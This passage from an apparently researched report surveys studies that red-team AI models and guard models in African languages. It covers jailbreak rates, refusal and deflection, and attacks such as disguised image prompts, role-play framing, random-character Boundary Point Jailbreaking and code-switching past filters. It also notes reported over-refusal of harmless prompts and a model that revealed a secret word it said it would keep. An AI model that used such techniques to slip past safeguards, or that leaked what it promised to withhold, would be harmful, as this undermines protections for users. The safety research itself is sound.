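Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, used some of Amplify's English queries to test guard models, which are separate models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They built the test in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-5 a query and its tags, including the country, and had it write five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond.
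2. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-235B wrote two short conversations that opened with the query. The assistant followed all the rules in one and broke at least one rule in the other.
3. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.
4. An automatic tool scored the translations, and the team dropped any pair whose rules or conversation scored below 70%. To choose that threshold, four native speakers each reviewed 20 pairs, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo.

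In one example, a Nigerian user asks whether to become a pastor, having heard that pastors are rich. GPT-5's rules forbid presenting the job as a way to get rich quickly. In the failing conversation, the assistant suggests that starting a ministry could be lucrative.

The African experts supplied only the opening question. The criteria for an acceptable answer in Nigeria or Malawi came from GPT-5, and all the African-language text came from Google Translate. Amplify had 578 queries that Malawians wrote in Chichewa, while UbuntuGuard has 39 machine-translated tests in the same language, listed under its other name, Nyanja. Abdullahi and colleagues also list South Africa among Amplify's countries, although the pilot paper does not. Their breakdown covers 6,210 queries, about 900 more than the pilot's English total, so they may have used a later release.

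The translation filter cut the test set from 3,572 pairs to 2,307. Swahili kept all 435 of its pairs, while Igbo fell from 388 to 98, mostly because the translations of the rules were poor. The filter removed every Tumbuka pair, which left ten languages.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of violations that a guard catches with the share of its flagged conversations that are violations. A guard that catches 80 of 100 violations and wrongly flags 20 acceptable conversations scores 80.

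| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
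| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The eight guards' average score fell from 71 in English to 52 when everything was in an African language. Only PolyGuard improved, and its gain was small.

However, half of these guards (the bottom four in the table) also did badly in English. Each query produced one good and one bad conversation, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67, and these four scored below that even in English. They are designed to detect fixed categories of harm, which are unlikely to include career advice about the ministry. Their scores probably reflect a mismatch with the test as much as any weakness in African languages.

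DynaGuard and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models are better evidence because they take the rules they are supposed to enforce as input. DynaGuard lost 7 points and the 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost 19. The 120B version lost 43, but only 14 when the rules stayed in English. This suggests that the translated rules caused much of its drop, and the rules were also the text that Google Translate handled worst. Keeping the rules in English might therefore be a simple fix for some guards, though DynaGuard did better with translated ones.

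General-purpose models also scored lower in African languages. DeepSeek-3.1 was the best of the seven tested with everything in an African language, but it scored 80.6 there, compared with 98.4 in English. The high English score also suggests that the violations were easy to spot, perhaps because language models wrote them. Real failures may be subtler in every language.

### Two exercises with image generators

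The other two African exercises tested models that generate images from text. In Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge that Google ran with several universities and the AI company Cohere, volunteers looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produce harmful images. For example, a prompt that mentions red paint might produce an image that seems to show blood.

The first round of the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, in 2023, drew no participants from Africa, so the organisers recruited there for the second, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes talks at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, webinars, office hours and an event in Lagos. In the second round, 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. But only 127 of the 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages, even though the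 organisers had made native-language prompts one of the round's themes. Some of the prompts mixed languages, for instance by putting the Swahili word for blood or the Igbo word for university into an English sentence.

Google later tried a more structured approach. In *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues worked with Bayero University in Kano, Nigeria, the University of Cape Coast in Ghana and two universities in India. Each agreed to recruit up to 200 students and 15 faculty supervisors, who would produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. Payment averaged $120 to $150 per person. The two African universities paid by the prompt and added extras such as certificates or internet data.

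Supervisors gave the students daily feedback and checked their submissions, and the researchers met the supervisors every week. The exercise produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images. In Nigeria, 183 students submitted 4,805 different prompts, and in Ghana, 81 students submitted 4,977. The image generators, which included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, were already old.

The training influenced what the students submitted. The workshops used red liquids as an example of a disguised violent prompt, and "red paint", "red wine" and "blood" became some of the most frequent terms in the submissions. The researchers then had to discourage students from using them. They also held the sessions in English, which may have led students to write more in English.

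Students found harms that the submission form had no category for. Ghanaian participants flagged a picture of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which breaks a local taboo, and one of a man waving with his left hand. They described such harms in free-text comments, which accompanied 21% of the Ghanaian submissions but only 0.3% of the Nigerian ones, so Rastogi and colleagues left Nigeria out of their analysis of the comments.

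Looking for disturbing images is also hard on people. The project budgeted for a counsellor at only one site, in Punjab, where about 39% of the students used the service. Students elsewhere received practical tips and a list of outside resources. Given how many students used the counsellor, projects of this kind should probably budget for one as standard.

Little of this shows how often chatbots fail. A chatbot might correctly describe a regional dish that an image generator draws as a burger. The recruiting method, the local taboos and the prompts do carry over to text, since image generators and chatbots can both use filters that check what a user types.

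Rastogi and colleagues tested two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on prompts that mixed languages and on versions in which Google Translate had translated the non-English words into English. ShieldGemma missed 39% of the mixed-language prompts whose English versions it flagged. For Perspective API, the figure was 25%.

The filters also wrongly flagged harmless prompts that mixed languages. One filter passed an English prompt about a man holding a rope but flagged it when the word "rope" was in Hausa. Overall, Perspective API flagged 20.6% of the mixed prompts and 20.9% of the English ones, while ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% and 5.5%. Mixing languages changed *which* prompts the filters caught much more than how many. An attacker can exploit this by trying several wordings, and ordinary users who mix languages will sometimes have harmless requests blocked. These figures pool the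 Indian and African prompts, so they may not hold for Hausa or Akan alone.

### Singapore's multilingual challenge

The best documented multilingual test of language models took place in Asia. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, brought together 54 participants from nine countries, mostly experts in language and culture. They tested four models for cultural bias: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23-8B and SEA-LION v3 9B. Each country's team used three of the models, in English and in a regional language such as Thai, Hindi or Malay.

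Participants had attended workshops beforehand to decide which biases mattered most in their countries. Indian participants added caste, for example, and South Koreans added physical appearance. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, not as hackers. A success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three, because the organisers wanted short examples for a later benchmark. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these totals for the in-person event:

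| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that participants flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Responses that annotators accepted as harmful | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA takes the gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the evidence is only indicative. That caution is justified because the figures are shares of flagged responses rather than of all prompts, so they are not attack success rates. The graders also differed. IMDA staff graded the English responses, and one annotator per country graded the regional ones. The higher figure could mean that the models were more biased in Thai or Malay, that participants judged bias better in their own languages, or that the country annotators were more lenient. IMDA does not give counts for individual languages, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

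IMDA's *Stress-testing AI*, a shorter account from January 2025, adds that participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful responses in English. It also reports that the same prompt could produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next.

Some prompts forced the model to choose between options, such as which of two ethnic groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects that models may simply have picked whichever group came first. A future exercise could easily test this by also asking each question with the order reversed.

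Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Each country had only about 150 regional-language responses, but annotators still struggled to finish in time. They needed to know both languages and the culture, and they disliked having to label borderline responses "harmful" or "not harmful". A virtual round in December with 308 participants from seven countries then produced another 3,104 flagged responses, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them.

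*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) presents the challenge as a model that most states or regions could copy. An African version would need many more annotators if it covered each country's main languages. Singapore assigned one regional language to each country at the in-person event, but Nigeria alone would need annotators for Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin.

### What recruitment buys and what it cannot show

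Recruitment gives organisers control over who takes part. Amplify could ensure that midwives wrote about maternal health, and Rastogi and colleagues could steer students away from repetitive prompts partway through. An open contest can offer prizes for variety but must accept whoever enters. However, choosing participants does not determine which language they write in. Amplify could have set a minimum number of Swahili queries, and a future project should probably set one.

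The participants also don't represent the wider population, including farmers who speak only Luganda. Amplify recruited professionals, and the image project recruited university students, who tend to be younger, better educated and more exposed to Western media than their neighbours.

None of these exercises measured how often language models fail on African-language prompts. Like Zindi's benchmark, the published results of the image project and the Singapore challenge leave out unsuccessful attempts. Amplify kept queries but collected no responses. Rashid and colleagues describe the queries as highly likely to draw unsafe responses, but this is a prediction because the contributors saw no responses while writing them.

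Testing it would be fairly cheap. Native speakers could grade a current model's responses to Amplify's 2,788 African-language queries and to a good English translation of each. At five minutes each, the African-language responses would take about 230 hours to grade.

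## Controlled tests: are models less safe in African languages?

To find out whether a model is less safe in Hausa than in English, researchers have to send it the same prompts in both languages and count every response, including the refusals. Several teams did this in 2026. In most of their tests, models refused harmful requests less often in African languages. But when the models failed to refuse, they often misread the prompt and wrote something useless rather than harmful.

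### TukaBench's prompts, languages and labels

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared English with seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. Its five prompt sets build on JailbreakBench, a widely used English test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and contain 986 prompts per language.

| Prompt set | Prompts | How the team made it |
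|---|---|---|
| Translated, harmful | 100 | Translated JailbreakBench's harmful prompts and kept the Western names and places |
| Translated, harmless | 100 | Did the same with its harmless prompts |
| Adapted | 100 | Rewrote the harmful prompts for African settings, then translated them |
| Locally written | 343 | Had people in Nigeria write new prompts in English, then translated them and changed the local details to suit each language |
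| Code-switched | 343 | Mixed English into the locally written prompts |

Software drafted each translation and native speakers corrected it. They earned $0.50 per prompt, in line with what they had quoted. A prompt took them four to ten minutes on average, which works out at $3 to $7.50 an hour.

The team also tried the locally written prompts on GPT-5.2 and dropped those it trivially refused. This made the set harder but also affects the comparison between languages, as discussed below.

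An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, labeled every response "jailbroken" (attack success), "refused" or "deflected". Its instructions defined a deflection as an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive response, which can include cases where the model understood the request but avoided answering it. The judge agreed with native speakers on only about 65% of the responses they checked, so small differences between the rates below may not be meaningful.

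The main results cover sixteen models:

- OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B
- Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8
- xAI: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3
- Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B
- Others: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen 3.5 27B

### Where the lost refusals went

The table gives averages over all sixteen models and the three harmful sets in a single language. Xhosa is missing because xAI retired some of the Grok models before the team finished testing them.

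| | English | Six African languages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 78.1% | 62.7% | −15.4 |
| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% | +14.0 |
| Attack success rate | 15.8% | 17.2% | +1.4 |

Every response has exactly one label, so a fall in refusals has to show up as a rise in one of the other two rows. Here 14.0 of the 15.4 lost points, or 91%, went to deflection. For every 1,000 prompts, switching from English to an African language meant 154 fewer refusals, 140 more deflections and 14 more harmful responses. (Averaging the sixteen models' own results gives slightly different African figures of 63.5%, 19.8% and 16.7%, but the pattern is the same.)

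These are net changes, so they don't show what happened to any particular prompt. A model might have refused one prompt in English but answered it harmfully in Igbo, while answering a second prompt harmfully in English but failing to understand it in Igbo. The attack success rate would be the same in both languages, even though the Igbo speaker had got past a safeguard that worked in English.

When deflections are excluded, 17% of responses in English were harmful, compared with 22% in the African languages. So the models were somewhat less safe in the African languages when they engaged with a request, but the gap is much smaller than the one Yong and colleagues found for GPT-4 in Zulu in 2023.

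The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate rose from 13.9% to 32.6% and GPT-4o's from 16.5% to 23.5%. The rate fell in six of the sixteen models, usually alongside more deflections. But Gemma 3 27B deflected about as often as it did in English and refused more (75.5%, up from 64.8%), so going by these labels, it really was safer in the African languages.

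Deflection is an imperfect measure of understanding. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 44.0% of the African-language prompts, but it also deflected 21.9% of the English ones, and it certainly understands English. Many of its deflections were probably evasive or incomplete answers.

The harmless prompts provide a partial check. For the eight models with published results, deflection on these prompts rose from 12.6% in English to 27.9% in the same six African languages. There is little reason for a model to deflect a harmless question more often in Yoruba than in English, so most of that rise probably comes from poorer understanding. The refusal rates on this set are harder to believe. The eight models reportedly refused 48% of the harmless English prompts, and GPT-5.2 refused 72%, although the set includes requests as mild as advice on getting an edge in online exams. The published instructions for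 the judge describe the user's prompt as a harmful request. If the team used the same wording for the harmless set, the judge may have counted ordinary caveats as refusals.

### Translated prompts and local ones

The overall averages hide a large difference between the prompt sets. Akinode and colleagues give separate results for nine models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3, Grok 4.3, the three Claude models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek 3.2). Averaged over those nine and the six African languages, they look like this:

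| Prompt set | Attack success, English | Attack success, African languages | Deflection, English | Deflection, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| Adapted | 17.0% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Locally written | 22.5% | 20.0% | 7.7% | 22.9% |

On the translated prompts, the attack success rate nearly tripled in the African languages. Refusals fell by 17.5 percentage points, and more than half of the lost refusals became harmful responses. The claim that lost refusals turn into deflections therefore holds for the pooled results but not for the translated prompts, which match most closely between languages. On the locally written prompts, attack success was slightly lower in the African languages and deflection tripled.

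Akinode and colleagues found that models gave more harmful responses to prompts about African places and institutions. They conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable, and that tests built only from translations understate the risk. Adapting the prompts this way raised the attack success rate by 11 points in English but only 5 in the African languages. Models seem to have trouble recognising harm in a Nigerian or Ugandan setting whatever the language, so a tester could find much of this weakness by writing in English.

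How the sets were built probably explains some of the difference too. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models on its English prompts or on similar ones. That would make the English rate of 5.8% unusually low and exaggerate the effect of translation. The local prompts were originally in English, and if the team applied the GPT-5.2 filter in English, it kept prompts that were hard to refuse in English but whose translations may have been less effective. That would make the effect of language look smaller than it is. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the translated set suggests and larger than the local set suggests.

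Adapting a prompt can also change the request. One JailbreakBench prompt is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version is about the tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan national exams, something a newspaper might reasonably explain. If a model answers only the adapted version, that may be because the request is milder.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared more closely matched pairs of prompts. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili rewrote literal translations of harmful prompts in more natural, local terms. The team calculated how likely four small models (Mistral, Llama, Qwen 2.5 and AfriqueQwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters) were to respond with a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was 1.05% for the literal versions and 1.15% for the local ones.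 This is only weak evidence against a large effect of cultural wording, because the models were already so unlikely to refuse the literal versions that local wording could hardly lower the figure.

Akinode and colleagues also ran an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds random characters to a prompt and tries several versions until one works. On the translated prompts, it raised GPT-5.2's attack success rate from 1% to 5% in English, and from 3% to 25% on average in the six African languages. Extra tries naturally make an attack more likely to succeed, but the English prompts got the same number of tries. GPT-5.2 looks almost equally safe in all of these languages when people ask directly, but not under a fairly simple attack.

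### Amharic and its script

Amharic had by far the most deflections on the locally written prompts. The nine models deflected 37.5% of the Amharic prompts on average, compared with 17.0% in Hausa, which Akinode and colleagues place at a similar resource level. Native speakers who labelled a sample of responses from five models marked 63% of the Amharic ones as deflections, compared with 10% in Hausa and 9% in Swahili.

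Akinode and colleagues suspect that the script is the cause. Amharic is the only one of the seven languages not written in the Latin alphabet. Tokenizers split its Ge'ez script into many more fragments, which may make the prompt harder to interpret. Oppong and colleagues found related problems in their small models, which often produced corrupted characters in Amharic. Qwen 2.5 was the worst affected.

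However, the results on the translated prompts don't fit this explanation well. The nine models deflected 7.2% of those prompts in Amharic and 8.6% in Hausa, so Amharic did slightly better even though its script and the tokenizers were the same as on the local set. The local prompts' Nigerian origin can't be the whole reason either, since Swahili had few deflections on them. Perhaps an inefficient script matters much more when a request is long and full of local names than when it is short and familiar. The examples Akinode and colleagues print suggest that the local prompts are longer, but the researchers did not test whether length made the difference.

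### Newer models

Three families in TukaBench's main results include more than one generation, which makes it possible to see whether African-language safety is improving. These are the averages for the six African languages:

| Model | Refusal | Deflection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.8% | 44.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
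| Grok 3 | 45.8% | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4 | 78.7% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.8% | 14.6% | 16.6% |

GPT and Grok improved a great deal. Each new version of GPT deflected less and refused more, and GPT-5.2 refused African-language prompts more often than GPT-4o refused English ones. Grok's improvement came between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4.3 refused about as often as Grok 4 and gave slightly more harmful responses. Progress in English safety seems to have carried over to African languages, at least for direct requests in these fairly widely spoken ones.

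Gemma was an exception. Its attack success rate in English fell from 26.1% to 15.4% between the two versions, but in the African languages it rose by a percentage point, and deflections rose too. Google's developers would have missed these increases if they had looked only at English results.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with native speakers as graders

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead of an LLM. They wrote 400 prompts in English, 172 adapted to Nigeria from earlier English test sets and 228 new. There were 100 prompts each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes, all with an explicit harmful purpose. A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations of the prompts into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated them into Nigerian Pidgin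 from scratch.

The six models were all old by the time the study came out in October 2026: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 101. Aya 101, from Cohere, was trained on 101 languages, including Yoruba. The results are based on a sample of 2,160 responses, 120 for each model in each language. Two native speakers per language marked whether each response was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

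Besides the attack success rate, Anyanwu and colleagues used three measures that help to separate safety from confusion:

- *Harmful content rate* = harmful responses ÷ (all responses − refusals)
- *Comprehension rate* = responses that show understanding ÷ all responses
- *Cross-lingual safety gap* = attack success rate in the other language − attack success rate in English

A positive gap means the model gave harmful responses more often than in English. All figures in this table are proportions, so 0.18 means 18%.

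| Model | English attack success | Yoruba gap | Yoruba comprehension | Pidgin gap | Pidgin comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.18 | +0.23 | 0.72 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | +0.15 | 0.31 | +0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.08 | +0.15 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | −0.23 | 0.08 | +0.12 | 0.50 |
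| Aya 101 | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o Mini refused about 56 of 120 English prompts and gave a harmful response to about 22. In Yoruba, it refused about one and gave a harmful response to about 49. The share of prompts that got a harmful response rose from 0.18 to 0.41, an increase of 0.23. With samples this small, chance could move that figure by about 0.11 either way, so the increase is real but its size is uncertain. The harmful content rate, which counts only the prompts the model didn't refuse, rose much less, from 0.34 to 0.41. Most of the extra harm therefore came from the model refusing far less often in Yoruba.

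Qwen3 32B seems to have done the opposite. Its attack success rate fell from 0.13 in English to 0.01 in Yoruba. But its refusal rate also fell, from 0.34 to 0.01, and it understood only 0.08 of the Yoruba prompts, or about 10 out of 120. That is too few to tell how safely it would behave if it understood the language.

The Pidgin results for the same model are a warning about what might happen when a model understands the prompts. Qwen3 understood 0.87 of the Pidgin prompts, probably because Pidgin shares so many words with English, and its attack success rate was 0.28, more than double the English rate. Llama 3.3 70B is an even clearer case. It refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English (0.36 and 0.38) and understood nearly as much (0.68 and 0.74), yet its rate of harmful responses almost doubled, from 0.16 to 0.31. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this increase.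 In English, many of the responses that weren't refusals were still harmless, for example because the model gave a balanced answer, but fewer were harmless in Pidgin.

Most of the average increase in attack success in Pidgin came from prompts about cultural stereotypes. Across the six models, attack success on these prompts rose from 0.26 in English to 0.44 in Pidgin. On harmful instructions it was 0.27 in both languages, and refusals were identical too. This suggests that the models detected requests for dangerous instructions equally well in both languages but missed more insults and generalisations about ethnic groups in Pidgin. However, the Pidgin graders may have been stricter than the English ones, which could explain some of the difference. Grading left a lot to judgement because overly positive generalisations counted as harmful, as well as negative ones.

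Refusals probably lowered some of the comprehension rates. GPT-4o Mini scored only 0.50 in English, which is too low to reflect how well it understands the language. Its refusal rate in English was 0.47, and the two rates add up to almost 1, so the graders probably counted a refusal without an explanation as a failure to understand. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused even more often but scored 0.98, perhaps because it explained its refusals. The comprehension rates are more reliable in Yoruba, where every model except Gemini refused almost no prompts.

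Failing to understand prompts can also raise a model's attack success rate. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so at least some of its harmful responses were to prompts it hadn't understood. It sometimes repeated the prompt over and over instead of answering, and if the prompt contained a slur, the graders may well have counted the repetition as harmful.

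A model can understand Yoruba and remain safe in it. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 55% and gave harmful responses to 6%. Including a language in training is not enough to ensure that a model understands it. Aya 101 was trained on Yoruba but understood only 28% of the prompts, and it answered some of them by repeating a greeting.

### Why LSR's larger drop is weaker evidence

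*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports the largest fall in refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The fall of 35 to 55 points is two to four times the average in TukaBench. Any results for Igala are useful, because safety tests almost never include it. But there are several reasons to trust these numbers less.

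The main problem is that the English prompts ask bluntly for something harmful, while those in the other languages ask for something similar inside a story, a historical account or a piece of folklore, often with the model playing a traditional ruler. Role-play and fiction are standard ways of getting past a model's safeguards in English, as the Zindi contest showed, so the comparison changes both the language and the attack technique. Faruna argues that language was the dominant factor, but showing that would require scoring an English version of each story alongside the others.

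Faruna also detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal in Hausa would count as compliance unless it was shorter than 20 words. The software treated any response that short as a likely refusal. Faruna didn't measure comprehension either, so a long, confused answer would count as compliance. Writing the prompts directly in each language, which Faruna hoped would control for poor understanding, avoids translation errors but doesn't help a model that barely knows Igala.

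Finally, one author wrote all the prompts, and native speakers had not reviewed them. There were only 14 per language, so a measured refusal rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%.

The published values of Faruna's summary measure don't match its formula. The formula is 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English), which gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61 for Igala. The published value is 0.55, which is the English refusal rate minus the Igala rate (90% − 35%). The values for the other three languages have the same error.

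The individual failures are more convincing than the rates. Faruna documents one harmful response in each of the four languages, including an explanation in Igala of how to prepare potentially lethal substances. The model refused the blunt English counterparts. These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are or whether the language caused them.

### When confusion looks like safety

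Attack success rates can rank languages in the wrong order of safety when models deflect more often in one language than in another. In the TukaBench sample that native speakers checked, 22.0% of the Igbo responses were harmful, compared with 29.2% of the Swahili ones, but 51.2% of the Igbo responses were deflections, compared with 9.2% in Swahili. Excluding deflections, which leaves only harmful responses and refusals, 45% were harmful in Igbo and 32% in Swahili.

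Deflections can also hide a difference between English and African languages in a single model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate was similar in English (39.9%) and the African languages (38.1%), but its refusal rate fell from 56.3% to 17.8%. Excluding deflections, the share of responses that were harmful rose from 41% to 68%.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten African languages. Models often failed to help with unsafe prompts because their command of the language was inadequate, not because they refused.

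Testers can avoid mistaking confusion for safety by also scoring usefulness. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which government AI institutes did this for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. A response counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant. On that measure, every language came within about 10 to 15% of English for both models. Kenya's institute graded the Swahili responses. Safeguards in Swahili were noticeably weak against jailbreaks, with only about half of the responses acceptable for at least one of the models. The Kenyan graders also saw responses that did not fit neatly under any of TukaBench's three labels. In one, the model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway.

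Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2 both understood more of TukaBench's locally written Amharic prompts than their predecessors did, but only GPT-5.2 became less harmful. Deflections fell from 50.1% with Grok 3 to 27.4% with Grok 4.3. Refusals replaced about three quarters of the lost deflections and harmful responses replaced the rest, raising the attack success rate from 13.1% to 18.4%. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, deflections fell from 43.7% to 31.2% and the attack success rate fell from 17.8% to 11.9%.

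Research on the models' internals may explain why a model can understand a harmful prompt and still not refuse it. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues took the average list for harmful English prompts, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and treated the difference as the model's English refusal signal. They then measured how much of this signal reappeared when they did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, less than 10% of it reappeared in each language, except for Swahili in Llama, where 27% did.

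This contrasts with Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' finding that refusals share a common direction across languages, but they studied languages in which the models had received safety training. The small models that Oppong and colleagues tested had received none in African languages. Poor comprehension could also explain much of the missing signal, especially in Twi and Amharic. It can't explain one of Mistral's Swahili responses, which was fluent and grammatical and helped with a harmful request, so Mistral evidently understood the prompt.

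Results can vary widely even between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each gave harmful responses to 2 of the English versions of TukaBench's 100 translated prompts. In Yoruba, Opus deflected 8 and gave harmful responses to 7, while Haiku deflected 22 and gave harmful responses to 58.

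## Controlled tests of code-switched prompts

The tests described so far compare English prompts with prompts written entirely in another language, but many Africans would ask the same question in a mixture of the two. Two studies that measured how mixing affects refusals used very different kinds of code-switched prompts, and their results seem to disagree. The earlier study found that prompts mixing up to ten languages drew harmful responses about twice as often as English prompts did. The later one, TukaBench, found that models usually refused more when English was mixed into an African language.

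### How researchers make mixed prompts

The most natural prompts probably come from bilingual people writing from scratch, as some volunteers did in Google's tests of image generators. This method is slow, and none of the studies below used it for a whole set of prompts.

Akinode and colleagues used AfriqueQwen-8B to draft the code-switched prompts for TukaBench. For each of the 343 locally written prompts, they gave the model the English text, the full translation and three examples of natural code-switching in the target language. Native speakers wrote the examples or, in some cases, spot-checked AI-written ones. A bilingual annotator then rewrote any draft that sounded unnatural, for $0.40 per prompt. Each language had only one such annotator, who left acceptable drafts unchanged, so the set probably keeps some patterns from the model's writing.

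Other researchers automate the whole process. Some follow a rule from linguistics, in which one language (the *matrix language*) supplies the grammar and the other supplies words or phrases. Others translate words at random. Take the sentence "Amina will go to the clinic tomorrow morning for a checkup." A Swahili speaker who mixes in English might say:

> Amina ataenda clinic kesho asubuhi kwa checkup.

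Translating words at random might instead produce "Amina will enda to the kliniki tomorrow asubuhi for a checkup", which uses the same two languages but which hardly anyone would say.

### Measuring the mixture

A common measure is the Code-Mixing Index (CMI), which is 0 for a sentence in one language and rises as the languages become more balanced:

CMI = 100 × (1 − *m* ÷ (*n* − *u*))

Here *n* is the number of words, *u* is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names, and *m* is the number from the most used language. The natural sentence about Amina has seven words. One is a name, four are Swahili and two are English, so its CMI is 100 × (1 − 4/6), or 33. A sentence that mixes two languages can't score above 50, because one of them always supplies at least half of the *n* − *u* words.

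The index doesn't measure naturalness. The random version has seven English words and three Swahili ones, so its CMI is 30, almost the same as the natural version's. The two sentences differ more in their number of *switch points*, where a word is in a different language from the one before. The natural one has three and the random one has six.

*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) measured code-switching in 61 hours of speech from YouTube and podcasts, across 16 languages and varieties used in Africa. The switches per minute below are calculated from its totals.

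| Language | Average CMI | Switches per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Akan | 28.2 | 13 |
| Igbo | 27.6 | 25 |
| Swahili | 25.7 | 29 |
| Yoruba | 22.9 | 33 |
| Amharic | 13.1 | 19 |
| Hausa | 13.1 | 20 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 4.2 | 10 |

Akan speakers switched rarely but used the two languages about equally, while Yoruba speakers switched often. Ashungafac and colleagues report by far the most switches in Swahili, but they counted per clip, and their Swahili clips are more than twice as long as the Yoruba ones. They also chose recordings that contained code-switching, so everyday speech is probably less mixed. Still, these figures give a rough idea of what a realistic test prompt should look like.

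### Up to ten languages in one prompt

The best-known test, in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), is far outside that range. It used MultiJail, 315 harmful English prompts that Deng and colleagues had paid people to translate into nine languages. Yoo, Yang and Lee gave GPT-4o each English prompt with its nine translations and asked it to merge them into one. The merged prompts contain 7.8 languages on average. English makes up 20.9% of the text, and each of the other languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%. A prompt with those proportions would have a CMI of about 79.

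The researchers ran the prompts on ten models in May and June 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and three sizes of Qwen 1.5. The main table gives attack success rates for six of them.

| Model | English | Javanese | Ten-language mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
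| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
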